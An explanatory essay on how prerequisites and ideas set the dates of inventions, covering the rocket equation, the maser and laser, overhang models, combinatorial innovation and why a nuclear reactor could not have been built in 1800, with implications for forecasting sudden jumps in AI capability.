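# Prerequisite technologies and the timing of inventions: can an idea arrive before it can be built, and what does that imply for sudden jumps in AI?

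## What it takes to turn an idea into a working technology

Every technology depends on earlier ones. Telescopes required people to know how to grind lenses, and electric street lights required a way to generate electricity. Writers on technology sometimes draw these dependencies as a "tech tree", a branching chart that links each invention to the ones it required. Asterisk's *The universal tech tree*, an essay by the maker of one such chart, traces the format to the 1980 board game *Civilization*. A tech tree shows the order in which inventions could appear, but not how long each takes to follow once its prerequisites exist. People have sometimes had a sound design for decades with no means of building it, and have also had the necessary parts for years without seeing how to put them together.

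The difference between having an idea and being able to build it matters to forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) because they disagree about whether a single discovery could produce, almost overnight, machines far more capable than any before. The same question underlies an old thought experiment about whether anyone could have built a nuclear reactor in 1800, given the right instructions.

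### Four inputs and three dates

The telescope shows what an invention may have to wait for. Its makers relied on the scientific knowledge that curved glass bends light. They also needed clear glass and the tools to grind it. Someone had to think of lining up two lenses at the right distance apart. It also helped to have a buyer, such as a navy that wanted to spot ships sooner.

A *prerequisite* is a material, tool, component, industry or piece of knowledge, including scientific knowledge, without which nobody can make a given technology work. *Material prerequisites* are the physical ones, which for the telescope are the glass and the grinding tools. The *idea* is the design or insight for combining the prerequisites, here by placing two lenses in line. A profitable use is a looser requirement. A telescope works whether or not anyone wants it, but without a buyer few people try to build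 one and nobody pays for better glass. The last input to arrive is the *binding constraint*, and it determines when the technology can appear.

The date of a technology can mean when the first example worked, when a version was first good enough to be useful, or when it came into wide use, and decades can separate these. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, found that first versions almost always have very little practical value. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to carry a message about as long as two tweets, and failed for good after three weeks. First versions are like this because builders trying to achieve something for the first time give up everything that does not help them achieve it. To get a First World War bomber over the ocean, for example,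 they devoted its whole capacity to range and left none for cargo.

The clearest exception in AI Impacts' collection is the first nuclear weapon. Wartime urgency, secrecy and a severe shortage of material pushed its designers to solve the practical problems before they tested anything. The pattern is also less certain than the examples suggest. The AI Impacts post gives a roughly 50% chance that at least one of its proposed patterns is mostly wrong, and its sample comes largely from technologies that people had already nominated as dramatic leaps.

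Different inputs can determine when an invention first works and when it becomes worth buying. An inventor with a new idea may get a weak device working at once, then wait years for the materials that make it good enough to sell. Anyone who calls an invention "late" or "on time" therefore has to specify which date they mean.

### A rocket on paper

Konstantin Tsiolkovskiy, a Russian schoolteacher, worked out how to reach space long before anyone could go. In *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903), he first ruled out the alternatives to rockets. Unmanned balloons had reached about 22 km, but to go much higher they would need envelopes that were thinner than cigarette paper or impractically large. A cannon as tall as the Eiffel Tower could in theory fire a shell to 300 km, but everything inside would press down with 1,001 times its normal weight during firing. A rocket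 avoids such extreme force because it accelerates gradually.

The calculation follows from the conservation of momentum. Each small puff of gas that leaves the tail pushes the rocket forward a little, and as the fuel burns away the same puff has less mass to push. Adding up all the puffs gives what is now the Tsiolkovsky rocket equation, in the more usual spelling:

*v* = *u* × ln(1 + *F*/*R*)

Here *v* is the rocket's final speed, *u* the speed of the exhaust, *F* the mass of fuel and *R* the mass of everything else, including the crew; ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, each further gain in speed takes far more fuel than the last, which makes a high exhaust speed more important. From the heat that hydrogen and oxygen release when they burn, Tsiolkovskiy calculated an exhaust speed of at most 5,700 metres per second, a figure he called somewhat exaggerated. At that exhaust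 speed, a rocket carrying three times its own mass in fuel would go almost fast enough to orbit, and one carrying six times its own mass would go almost fast enough to leave the Earth for good. These results ignore gravity and air during the climb, which he took up later in the paper.

If the exhaust came out at only a third of that speed, reaching orbital speed would take 63 times the rocket's mass in fuel instead of three. This is why the choice of liquid fuel was important. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the calculation showed that liquid fuels could get a rocket to orbital speed and that solid ones like gunpowder could not.

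By 1903 the idea and the physics existed, and the fuels were within reach. Tsiolkovskiy thought that liquefying hydrogen and oxygen posed "no special difficulty". But nobody had a working engine. It needed pumps to feed in the liquids, a combustion tube that would not melt, and automatic steering, for which he suggested spinning disks and a plate in the exhaust stream. He did not claim to have solved these problems and guessed that solving them would take "a thousand times more work".

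The first rocket to reach space, a V-2 built for the German army during the war, flew in June 1944, 41 years after the 1903 paper. It burned alcohol with liquid oxygen, steered by gyroscopes, and rose to 176 km before falling back. The full delay was longer, because the paper was about orbits and travel beyond them, and the V-2 reached only about a fifth of orbital speed. Sputnik, the first satellite, went up in 1957, 54 years after the paper.

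Having the idea early seems to have brought the hardware forward very little. The editors who reprinted Tsiolkovskiy's article in English judge that it had minimal effect on rocket research around the world, because nobody translated it until much later. The American Robert Goddard repeated much of the work seventeen years after the article and began experiments with liquid fuel six years after that. More than one person could evidently reach the insight, but the engineering still took decades. A famous success like this is limited evidence, though. Epoch AI, which uses the case to argue that people can sometimes map out a technology long before it exists, admits it picked its examples to make the point.

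### The parts of the maser

The maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, is the opposite case. It uses stimulated emission, an effect Albert Einstein proposed in 1916. An atom or molecule can be in a low-energy or a high-energy state. When a wave of the right frequency passes an atom in the high state, it can make the atom drop to the low state and add the released energy to the wave. This ordinarily goes unnoticed because most atoms are in the low state, where they absorb the wave instead. If more atoms were in the high state than the low one, the wave would come out stronger than it went in.

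The other ingredient was the feedback oscillator, an amplifier that returns part of its output to its own input to sustain a steady signal. Radio engineers were using them routinely by the 1920s. Experiments confirmed stimulated emission in the same decade, but physicists considered it a matter of academic interest, according to the optics society Optica. The Russian physicist Valentin Fabrikant proposed using it to amplify light in 1939 but did not pursue the idea. Charles Townes, at Columbia University in New York, did not combine stimulated emission with feedback until 1951. His idea was to collect high-energy ammonia molecules in a metal cavity that would reflect microwaves back through them, so that the emission would stimulate more emission.

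The first maser ran in 1954. Townes (2010), in *Development of the physics of microwaves*, recalls that almost two years into the work, the past and present heads of the physics department, I. I. Rabi and Polykarp Kusch, came into the laboratory and told him to stop wasting the department's money. Both were experts in molecular beams, the technique Townes was using to separate the high-energy molecules. The department already had this main prerequisite, but Rabi and Kusch did not believe the combination would work.

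Townes thought the idea was the last thing to arrive for the maser and laser. He told Cowen in *Laser pioneer reflects on making Einstein's idea real* that both "could have been developed much earlier", and in *The first laser* he asks why nobody invented the laser by about 1930, when at least some people understood all the necessary physics. But understanding the physics is only one prerequisite. Siegman (2006), in *Einstein, masers, and lasers*, doubts that a physicist in 1916 would have known the concept of feedback, or perhaps have encountered any kind of amplifier, which is a good reason not to measure the delay from Einstein's proposal. Townes also chose ammonia and microwaves partly because the laboratory already had plenty of microwave equipment. He had worked in that field on radar during the Second World War. The idea for the maser came about six years after the end of the war,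 compared with 35 years after Einstein's proposal.

The laser is the stronger case for a long delay. Theodore Maiman's first laser, in May 1960, consisted of little more than a powerful flash lamp and a ruby rod with silvered surfaces. It needed neither microwave gear nor molecular beams, and AI Impacts notes that intense electric discharge lamps existed by the 1930s. It is harder to say whether a good enough lamp and ruby existed then.

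People found paying uses for the maser and the laser after they were built, so the lack of such uses did not hold either device back. Townes's group built a second maser in 1955, and its frequency was so pure that it became a candidate for setting frequency standards, according to a timeline by the American Institute of Physics. Townes remembers people calling the laser "a solution looking for a problem", yet surgeons used one on an eye within 18 months. Supermarket scanners and optical-fibre communications later brought lasers into daily life. They mostly use the small semiconductor type that General Electric researchers first operated in 1962.

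### The argument, and the case against it

If the rocket is typical and material prerequisites usually arrive last, a clever idea alone cannot make a technology arrive much sooner, because its inventor must wait for the same engines, alloys or chips as everyone else. Sudden jumps should also be rare. Materials and tools tend to improve in small steps, through the work of many firms, and if inventors start building as soon as the parts are barely good enough, the first device will be barely good enough too.

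*The future of AI is already written* (2025) is one of the strongest statements of this view. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, argue in it that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. The sociologist Robert K. Merton called independent multiple discovery "the dominant pattern".

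Such coincidences suggest that something new had come within reach of both inventors, but it may not have been a material. New scientific knowledge, available to everyone at once, would produce the same pattern. We also can't tell from them how long the invention had been possible before two people came up with it. That requires a survey of invention dates.

The opposing view is that some fields lack a key idea, and may go on lacking it for a long time while the other prerequisites accumulate. Whoever finally has the idea can then build something powerful quickly and cheaply, with little warning to anyone else. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects AI to develop this way. He believes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that today's language models lack. He takes the human brain as proof that this core exists, because a single design, compact enough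 for a rather small genome to specify, invented both farming and rocket ships without modification. Byrnes guesses that once someone finds the core, it would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research to turn a system that looks barely relevant into a superintelligent one.

The brain shows that some such mechanism is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how soon anyone will find it or how much computing power it would need on a chip. Byrnes also concedes that highly profitable breakthroughs rather rarely arrive many years after they could have, and offers wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions as exceptions. The essay also draws a comparison with the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was still unsolved when Byrnes wrote in 2025, despite a million-dollar prize. A large reward does not guarantee that an idea will arrive by a given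 time, and a long delay does not necessarily mean that the answer is complicated. Byrnes points out that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover.

### Why AI forecasters ask

Applying this argument to AI takes only four terms. *Compute* is the computing power used to train, test or run AI systems. An *algorithm* is a procedure that a computer follows, including the procedure by which an AI system learns. *Training* is the process in which a computer adjusts a system's internal numbers, usually using large amounts of data, until the system performs well. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

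Compute is a material prerequisite because it comes from chips, factories and power stations, while a new algorithm is closer to an idea. If compute sets the pace, forecasters can watch chips and spending and expect to see transformative AI coming. For example, Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia that enough compute to train GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. If a missing algorithm sets the pace, forecasters can't get this warning from chip sales. According to Grace's *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (2015), some people find a jump more plausible in AI than elsewhere because software seems open to groundbreaking insights and nobody has to build a factory to deploy a new algorithm. Grace also observed that massive jumps have been exceptions in history.

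Capable AI systems might supply enormous numbers of ideas, which again raises the question of what it takes to turn ideas into working technologies. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, quotes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects that a vast population of superhuman AI agents will likely develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) a year or two after starting work. Her forecast assumes that a shortage of very able workers is the main obstacle to such technologies. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very fast once it automates its own research, but complains that hardly anyone has worked out how hard the spacecraft would be to build.

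## How the last missing input sets the date and the size of the jump

More thinkers can make a technology arrive sooner only if the last missing input is an idea. A small model shows when this is true and how far the first version will exceed the bare minimum if the idea does come last.

### The latest arrival sets the date

Suppose a device has *n* prerequisites. Write *p*₁ for the year in which the first of them becomes good enough for the job, *p*₂ for the second, and so on. Nobody can build the device until all of them are ready, so it becomes feasible in the year

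*F* = max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ)

where "max" picks out the latest date. Someone must also have the idea, in year *I*, and then spend *B* years building. The first working example appears in the year

*R* = max(*F*, *I*) + *B*

The *waiting time* is *R* − *F*, the years between the date when the device first became possible and the date when somebody made it. If the idea comes after the prerequisites, part of that wait is *H* = *I* − *F*, the years when the parts were ready but nobody knew how to combine them. The parts usually keep improving during those years, and the *overhang* is how far they improve beyond the minimum the device needs.

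The idea for the maser came in 1951 (*I*), and building it took about three years (*B*). If the last prerequisite was wartime microwave equipment, which arrived in about 1945 (*F*), the overhang (*H*) was six years and the waiting time was nine. Tsiolkovskiy's rocket had no overhang of this kind, because the idea came before the last prerequisite.

Getting the last missing input sooner often brings an invention forward by less than one would hope. Suppose the idea for a device dates from 1910 and its prerequisites arrive in 1900, 1920, 1935 and 1950. The device can't be built until 1950, and having the idea in 1850 would not change that. Bringing the last prerequisite forward 40 years, to 1910, would gain only 15 years, because the device would still need the one that arrives in 1935.

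The model also gives a crude first guess at how often ideas come last. If a device needs nine prerequisites and one idea, and the ten dates fall at random over a century, the idea comes last one time in ten, and the average gap between the last arrival and the one before it is about nine years. With only three prerequisites, the idea comes last one time in four, and the average gap is 20 years. The idea should therefore come last more often for simple devices than for complicated ones, and after a longer gap.

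### How far above the minimum the first version starts

Let the key prerequisite improve by a fraction *g* each year, starting from the bare minimum in year *F*. By the time the idea arrives, the prerequisite has reached

(1 + *g*)^*H*

times the minimum. At 40% a year, an idea that comes five years late finds parts about 5.4 times better than they had to be, and one that comes 20 years late finds them about 840 times better. At 5% a year, the same 20 years leave a surplus of only 2.7 times. A late idea can therefore have dramatic effects in a field whose inputs improve very quickly, and much less in one that depends on slow-moving materials.

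A device doesn't always improve in proportion to its parts. If performance grows with the square root of the key input, an 840-fold surplus makes the first version 29 times better than the minimum. Rockets gain even less, because of the logarithm in Tsiolkovskiy's equation. A rocket carrying three times its empty mass in fuel would go less than six times as fast if it could carry 840 times as much fuel.

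Whether the result counts as a jump depends on what people could do before. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) calls an advance a *discontinuity* when it pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend. The size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. Older methods have a trend of their own, and may owe part of it to the very parts that the new device will use. If they improve by a fraction *r* each year, the new device's lead over them is

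((1 + *g*) / (1 + *r*))^*H*

provided that a bare-minimum version would just have matched them in year *F* and that performance rises in proportion to the key input. The table takes *g* as 40% a year.

| Yearly improvement of older methods | Lead if the idea is 5 years late | Lead if the idea is 20 years late |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 times (13 years of progress) | 124 times (51 years) |
| 20% | 2.2 times (4 years) | 22 times (17 years) |
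| 30% | 1.5 times (1 year) | 4.4 times (6 years) |
| 40% | none | none |

In the last row, the older methods already get the full benefit of the improved parts, so the overhang produces no jump, however late the idea arrives. AI Impacts gives the example of a new audio player. Its makers can copy it onto millions of computers at once, but almost all of those computers already run a slightly worse player. The new idea still contributes its own improvement. If it doubles performance in a field that improves by 40% a year, the doubling equals two years of progress.

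Parts also improve only if somebody pays for the work. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* partly explains the lack of overhangs by noting that a technology may be a major source of demand for its own inputs. Very fast cars create almost none of the demand for jet engines, so the engines improve whether or not anyone builds such cars. But if the missing device would have been the main source of demand for its parts, they may hardly improve until it exists, and *g* is close to zero. The lessons that come from building the device can't accumulate in advance either. Nuclear power was getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of looser rules hope to return to the costs of the 1960s, but AI Impacts points out that they don't expect the far lower costs that the old trend would have reached by now.

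The same post reports a search for overhangs in several hundred graphs of technological progress and summarizes the result in one word, "No". The search was for technologies that an outside event such as a war or a ban had paused while their inputs kept improving, and that then caught up quickly. The result is good evidence about those cases but much weaker evidence about late ideas. A device that nobody has thought of has no costs or sales to plot, so its overhang would not appear in such a graph as a pause.

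### When the dates depend on one another

The dates are rarely as fixed and separate as the model assumes. Builders can often find a substitute for a prerequisite that has not arrived. The V-2, for example, burned alcohol instead of the liquid hydrogen Tsiolkovskiy had proposed, which gave it a slower exhaust. When more than one set of parts would work, *F* is the earliest date at which any complete set is ready. If the best design becomes feasible in 1950 and a cruder one in 1930, *F* is 1930. Showing that an invention "had to wait" for a certain material therefore requires showing that no substitute would have worked.

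In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) used a computer program to invent electronic circuits by trial and error, starting from a single logic gate, a part that turns simple on-off inputs into an on-off output. At each step, the program wired together between 2 and 12 existing circuits at random and compared the result with a list of useful functions, such as adding two numbers. Any circuit that performed one of these functions better or more efficiently than its predecessors became available as a part for later steps. When Arthur and Polak started the program from a different gate, it reached circuits of similar complexity by another path. In some runs, it built a circuit for a more complicated function before one for a simpler function, used the complicated circuit heavily as a substitute, and relied on it less as more efficient parts became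 available.

People can also make a missing prerequisite on purpose once they know what it is for, so an early idea may bring *F* forward. The circuit experiment suggests that this requires goals for the intermediate steps as well as for the final device. With a short list of goals that led step by step towards addition, the program produced a circuit for adding two eight-digit binary numbers within 64,000 steps. With a long and varied list, some runs needed more than 675,000 steps to add even four-digit numbers. Arthur and Polak then removed one intermediate goal from the short list, a circuit that adds two digits and a carry. After a million steps the program still could not add two-digit numbers. The list still included the final goals, but it no longer had a goal that would make the program keep the part it needed to reach them.

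Engineers have an advantage over random wiring because they can reason backwards from a goal to a list of the parts it requires, as Tsiolkovskiy did for the rocket. But the list speeds up invention only if someone reads it and pays for the work.

Ideas in turn depend on tools. Arthur (2009), in *Does Technology Evolve?*, describes how people use existing technologies to capture newly discovered phenomena, which then become building blocks for further technologies. Townes's wartime work with microwaves, for example, led him to the maser. If people tend to get ideas from working with the relevant parts, *I* will usually follow soon after *F*. Long overhangs should then be rarer than the random scatter of dates suggests.

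Prerequisites have their own prerequisites. Arthur and Polak trace radio to 1912, when engineers combined the triode, an early vacuum tube, with other parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier made the oscillator possible, and together they led to a circuit for shifting a signal's frequency. These circuits led to transmitters and receivers for continuous radio waves, and then to broadcasting. The date each device is finished is one of the dates *p* for the next, so the longest chain sets the date of the final invention.

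Extra workers can shorten such a chain only up to a point. Suppose it has five links of four years each, and each link includes two years of tests that nobody can speed up. Even an unlimited workforce could only cut the total from 20 years to ten. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, makes a similar point about research on AI algorithms, arguing that 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten. Some discoveries depend on the results of earlier experiments, which take time. The figures are illustrative, and the share of work that has to happen in sequence varies a great deal between real projects.

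### Three routes to a jump

A commenter on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, the copy of the AI Impacts post on the forum LessWrong, objects that overhangs are everywhere, because every technology known to be possible is in some sort of overhang once its first prerequisite exists. The commenter suggests that flying cars are in "aluminum overhang". This is a fair point about individual inputs, but surplus aluminium has no effect while something else is holding flying cars back.

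Whether a surplus produces a jump is easiest to see for a device that works only as well as its weakest input allows. When we measure every input as a multiple of the minimum the device needs, the device first works when the lowest multiple reaches 1. If the last input improves gradually and builders are ready for it, the first device is barely adequate, and its performance then rises with that input until another becomes the weakest. For example, if all the others stand at 840 times the minimum and the last one doubles every year, performance grows very fast, but without a jump, for the almost ten years it takes to use up the surplus.

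A jump can happen when the last missing input is an idea. A design can be absent one year and complete the next, and it can then use all the surplus that has built up in the other inputs. Sandberg and Carl Shulman applied this reasoning to AI in a 2010 talk, warning of a "hardware overhang", computing power that would already be available when the right software was invented. For a jump to happen, older methods must also have failed to use the surplus. Some ideas arrive in pieces, and the first version may fail to use most of what its components can do. AI Impacts adds that society has already invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare.

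A prerequisite can also arrive suddenly, already far better than the minimum needed, as the jet engine did for builders of record-breaking cars. Progress in the land speed record stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry to other work, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Aircraft makers developed the jet engine in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the technology was already mature. A jet-powered car first set the record in 1963, and two years of extremely rapid progress followed, although the record never quite caught up with its pre-war trend. AI Impacts treats this as the closest thing to an overhang in its search. It also suggests that a more important technology would have attracted enough money for someone to fit a jet engine sooner, making progress smoother.

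Most new generations of optical-fibre cable required one major design change, but the step from the third to the fourth required three at once. The fourth generation came later than the trend suggested, and the growth that followed was faster. The three changes could help only in combination, so none could produce the intermediate gains that would have kept progress smooth. In this case, the faster growth brought the cables back to their old trend but not above it.

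The remaining route to a sudden jump needs no surplus. A *threshold* is a point at which a small improvement in an input makes a device start working. If boats gradually get better, eventually one can reach the next island, and all the island's resources become available at once, even though the boat may be only slightly better than last year's.

AI Impacts has a good reply to this for thresholds that people can see coming, which is that they will spend more to reach them, and the extra cost will offset much of the gain. Suppose guns can now fire a bullet at 100 metres per second, and would be a hundred times more useful just above 500 than just below. Manufacturers who know this will spend heavily to reach 500, up to the point where the faster gun costs nearly a hundred times as much. The speed of guns may then jump while their value for money hardly changes. Nuclear weapons seem to fit,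 because they were a sudden leap in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument with uncertain support. The argument also assumes that spending more speeds up progress. If nobody knows where the threshold is, or if the missing part will take ten years however much is spent, there will be little advance spending to offset the gain.

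### How one new component can complete many products

The model so far follows one device at a time, but a new part is often useful in many devices. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term *adjacent possible* for what a system could produce next from what it already contains. In *The Adjacent Possible* (2003), he suggests that living systems on average keep expanding into it, and that each expansion increases the variety of what can happen next. For technology, the adjacent possible is roughly the set of devices whose prerequisites all exist.

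*The TAP equation* (2022) studies a formula for this kind of growth, named after the "theory of the adjacent possible". If *M* objects exist now, the number at the next step is

*M*(1 − *μ*) + *α*₂ × (number of pairs) + *α*₃ × (number of triples) + …

Here *μ* is the share of objects that disappear at each step. Each *α* is the share of combinations of a given size that yield something new, and it gets smaller as the combinations get larger. Suppose that nothing disappears, that only pairs count, and that one pair in a hundred works. Ten objects form 45 pairs and produce on average less than one new object. A hundred form 4,950 pairs and produce about 50, and a thousand produce about 5,000. Growth is hardly noticeable for a long time and then explosive. But the explosion depends on the success rate holding steady as the number of combinations soars, which requires somebody to keep trying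 them.

Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2017), in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, instead used a fixed list of products and counted how many a person could make from a given set of components. One of their lists contained 56,498 recipes that use 381 ingredients. A cook with a third of the ingredients could make only 597 of the recipes, about 1%, because each recipe requires all its ingredients. With a third of the ingredients, the chance of having all *c* that a given recipe needs is about (1/3)^*c*, which is one in nine for two ingredients and about one in 59,000 for ten. Complex products therefore become possible late, and many of them within a short period.

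A smaller example shows how the order of arrival affects the size of the jump. Take four components, A, B, C and X, and five products: AB, ABX, ACX, BCX and ABCX. If X arrives last, only AB is possible beforehand, and X makes the other four possible at once. If X arrives first, it completes nothing. Adding A and B then allows two products, and adding C allows the other three. The same four products need X in both cases, but an observer would call X a breakthrough only if it arrived last.

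Fink and colleagues found the same effect in their recipes. Cocoa was more useful than cayenne in the small kitchen but less useful in the large one, because cayenne recipes tend to need more ingredients. In an earlier version of the paper (2016), they tested whether they could have predicted this from the small kitchen, which had 43 possible recipes with cayenne and 89 with cocoa. From these recipes, they forecast about 3,569 with cayenne and 1,485 with cocoa for the full kitchen, which put the two ingredients in the right order. The true totals were 7,950 and 4,801. The forecasts were too low partly because the most complex recipes did not appear in the small kitchen. A forecaster who extrapolates from today's products has the same difficulty.

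Finished products can also become components. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (Fink and Teimouri, 2019) gives the example of GPS, which requires at least 13 basic parts, or three if one can start with atomic clocks, satellites and receivers. If an inventor has nine in ten of all components, the chance of having 13 particular ones is about 25%, against 73% for three. But few combinations are worth turning into a single part. Of the roughly 65 million combinations of up to five ingredients that occur together in recipes, fewer than 10,000 increased the number of dishes a cook could expect to make when treated as a single ingredient. Almost all of these were complete recipes. This fits the history of radio, in which each useful device became a part of the next.

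In Arthur and Polak's simulation, too, inventions arrived in clusters. Soon after the program found a circuit for "or", which turns on if either of two inputs is on, it found versions with three, four and five inputs. A burst like this increases the number of things people can make, but it need not bring a jump in how well any of them works. The recipe model treats all products as equal, and its ingredients never improve. It also assumes that a cook with the right ingredients already knows the recipe, so it describes when products become feasible, not when someone will think of them.

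Kauffman doubts that anyone could list in advance every possible invention and the inputs it needs. He points out that the Romans had machines for throwing heavy rocks but no idea of a cruise missile. If he is right, forecasters can use the latest-arrival model only for a device that someone has already described, as Tsiolkovskiy had described the rocket. Devices that nobody has imagined yet are the most likely to arrive with an overhang.

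## Could a nuclear reactor have been built in 1800?

Engineers can now describe a nuclear reactor completely, so the latest-arrival model applies to it. Suppose the best workshops of 1800 had received that description, including the physics, dimensions, materials and instructions for a safe start. It would have given them all the scientific knowledge they lacked, but no uranium or graphite. They could have cut the bricks and built the frame, but they could not have made graphite and uranium pure enough for the reaction to sustain itself, and they would have struggled to measure how impure their materials were.

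### Chicago Pile-1

The first reactor was a stack of black bricks in a squash court under the stands of a disused football field in Chicago. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started it on 2 December 1942. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, lists about 350 tonnes of graphite, 36.6 tonnes of uranium oxide and 5.6 tonnes of uranium metal. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016) puts the cost of the materials at about $1 million. On its first run the reactor produced half a watt, less than a hundredth of the heat a person gives off at rest.

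Uranium atoms can split, or *fission*, when a neutron (an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei) hits them. Each split releases energy and two or three new neutrons, which can split more atoms in a chain reaction. But only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, a survey of about 90 early piles, explains that slowing the neutrons down solves this problem. Neutrons leave a fission at about 20 million metres per second. Once they slow to a few thousand, a uranium-235 nucleus is over 200 times more likely to split than a uranium-238 nucleus is to capture them, which is enough to make up for uranium-235's rarity.

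The *moderator* is the material that slows the neutrons, and it must do so without absorbing many of them. Graphite and heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen) both work. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons to work with natural uranium, so the power stations that use it today need fuel with extra uranium-235. In Fermi's pile, the lumps of uranium were about 21 cm apart, so that neutrons slowed down in the graphite between lumps. This helped them get past the intermediate speeds at which uranium-238 captures neutrons most strongly.

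Craftsmen of 1800 could have done much of the construction. Fermi's team shaped 40,000 graphite bricks with ordinary woodworking machines and drilled 22,000 holes using bits ground from old files. A timber frame supported the pile. The team pressed the uranium oxide into lumps with a hydraulic press, a machine Joseph Bramah had patented in 1795. Cutting bricks by hand to within five thousandths of an inch would have been slow, but it would have required no new science.

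### Why purity decided whether the pile worked

Smyth says in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, that the whole uranium project depended on a single number, the *multiplication factor*, *k*. It is the number of new neutrons each generation produces, divided by the number in that generation. If 100 neutrons produce 105, *k* is 1.05 and the reaction grows, but if they produce 99, *k* is 0.99 and the reaction dies out.

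A pile with *k* below 1 still multiplies neutrons from an outside source. Each source neutron leads to 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons in all, which is about eight when *k* is 0.87 and 50 when it is 0.98. But every chain ends, and the activity stops when someone removes the source. Such a pile is useful for measurements but not for producing heat, even at 0.98, so *k* = 1 is the threshold for a power source.

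Some neutrons also escape through the sides, so physicists first calculated *k* for an infinitely large pile of the same materials. If that figure is above 1, a real pile can work once it is big enough. For a sphere, the formulas in Fermi's report give a critical radius of roughly

*R* = π*L* / √(*k* − 1)

where *L*, about 26 cm, measures how far a neutron typically travels between its release and its capture. As *k* falls towards 1, the necessary radius grows without limit. The table applies this formula to the experimental piles that came before the reactor. Most of the values of *k* come from Smyth and Fermi. The figure for the first Speer graphite comes from Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*.

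| Materials | *k* for an infinite pile | Radius needed |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial uranium oxide, autumn 1941 | 0.87 | no size works |
| Oxide with under 1% impurities, May 1942 | 0.98 | no size works |
| Pile with new graphite from the Speer company, May 1942 | 0.995 | no size works |
| Oxide purified with ether, July 1942 | 1.007 | about 10 m |
| Pressed pure oxide in Speer graphite, late 1942 | 1.032 | 4.7 m |
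| Pressed pure oxide in AGOT graphite, late 1942 | 1.039 | 4.1 m |
| Uranium metal in AGOT graphite, late 1942 | 1.07 | 3.1 m |

AGOT was the purest graphite the National Carbon Company could make. The finished reactor combined several of these materials, with the best near the centre, and had an average *k* of about 1.054 before losses through the sides, which reduced its effective *k* to 1.0006. A reactor made from the July materials would have needed about 22 times the volume of the finished one, and more than 7,000 tonnes of graphite.

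The worst impurity in graphite is boron. By Park and colleagues' figures, a boron atom captures slow neutrons about 240,000 times as readily as a carbon atom, so one boron atom per million carbon atoms raises the graphite's absorption by about a quarter. A few more per million would have eliminated the margin of an oxide pile, even one built with AGOT graphite.

### What the workshops of 1800 lacked

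Several of the prerequisites had existed in some form for decades before anyone could supply them in the necessary purity or amount.

| Prerequisite | First forms | Good enough for a reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Identified 1789; isolated as metal 1841 | Pure oxide by the tonne, July 1942; metal by the tonne, late 1942 |
| Graphite | Natural graphite, before 1800; electric-furnace graphite, 1890s | 1942 |
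| Heavy water | 1930s | Used in a reactor, 1944 |
| Neutron detection | Gold-leaf electroscope, 1780s; neutron identified 1932 | 1930s |
| Electricity supply | Battery, 1800; generator, 1831 | Public power stations, from the 1880s |
| Steam power | Steam engine, 1712; steam turbine, 1884 | First usable nuclear electricity, 1951 |

Martin Klaproth identified uranium in 1789 in pitchblende, a black ore that silver miners used to throw away. He believed he had isolated the metal, but he had made an oxide. Eugène Péligot obtained the metal in 1841. A pile does not strictly need the metal, though. By the formula above, a pile of pure oxide in AGOT graphite would have worked at about one and a half times the volume of Fermi's.

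Purifying the oxide took much longer. In 1941, 152 years after Klaproth's discovery, the commercial product still contained 2 to 5% impurities. Smyth describes how J. I. Hoffman, at the US National Bureau of Standards, removed them in a single step by dissolving a uranium salt in ether, which left the impurities behind. Chemists of 1800 already had ether and nitric acid, so the description would have saved them a great deal of time here. They would still have needed dozens of tonnes of uranium, which then had hardly any use. A trade in uranium pigments for glass and pottery developed around Joachimsthal in Bohemia only in the 1850s.

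Graphite is the more serious obstacle. Natural graphite was sold as pencil lead in 1800, but it typically contains at least a few per cent ash, compared with 0.03% in AGOT graphite. Park and colleagues explain that manufacturers make the pure kind by heating coke, a carbon-rich fuel residue, to at least 2,400 °C. The furnaces are electric and airless because carbon catches fire in oxygen at about 700 °C. Even without losses, heating 350 tonnes of carbon to 3,000 °C takes roughly 550 megawatt-hours. Alessandro Volta announced the first battery in 1800, and a battery delivering a steady ten watts would have taken more than 6,000 years to supply that much energy.

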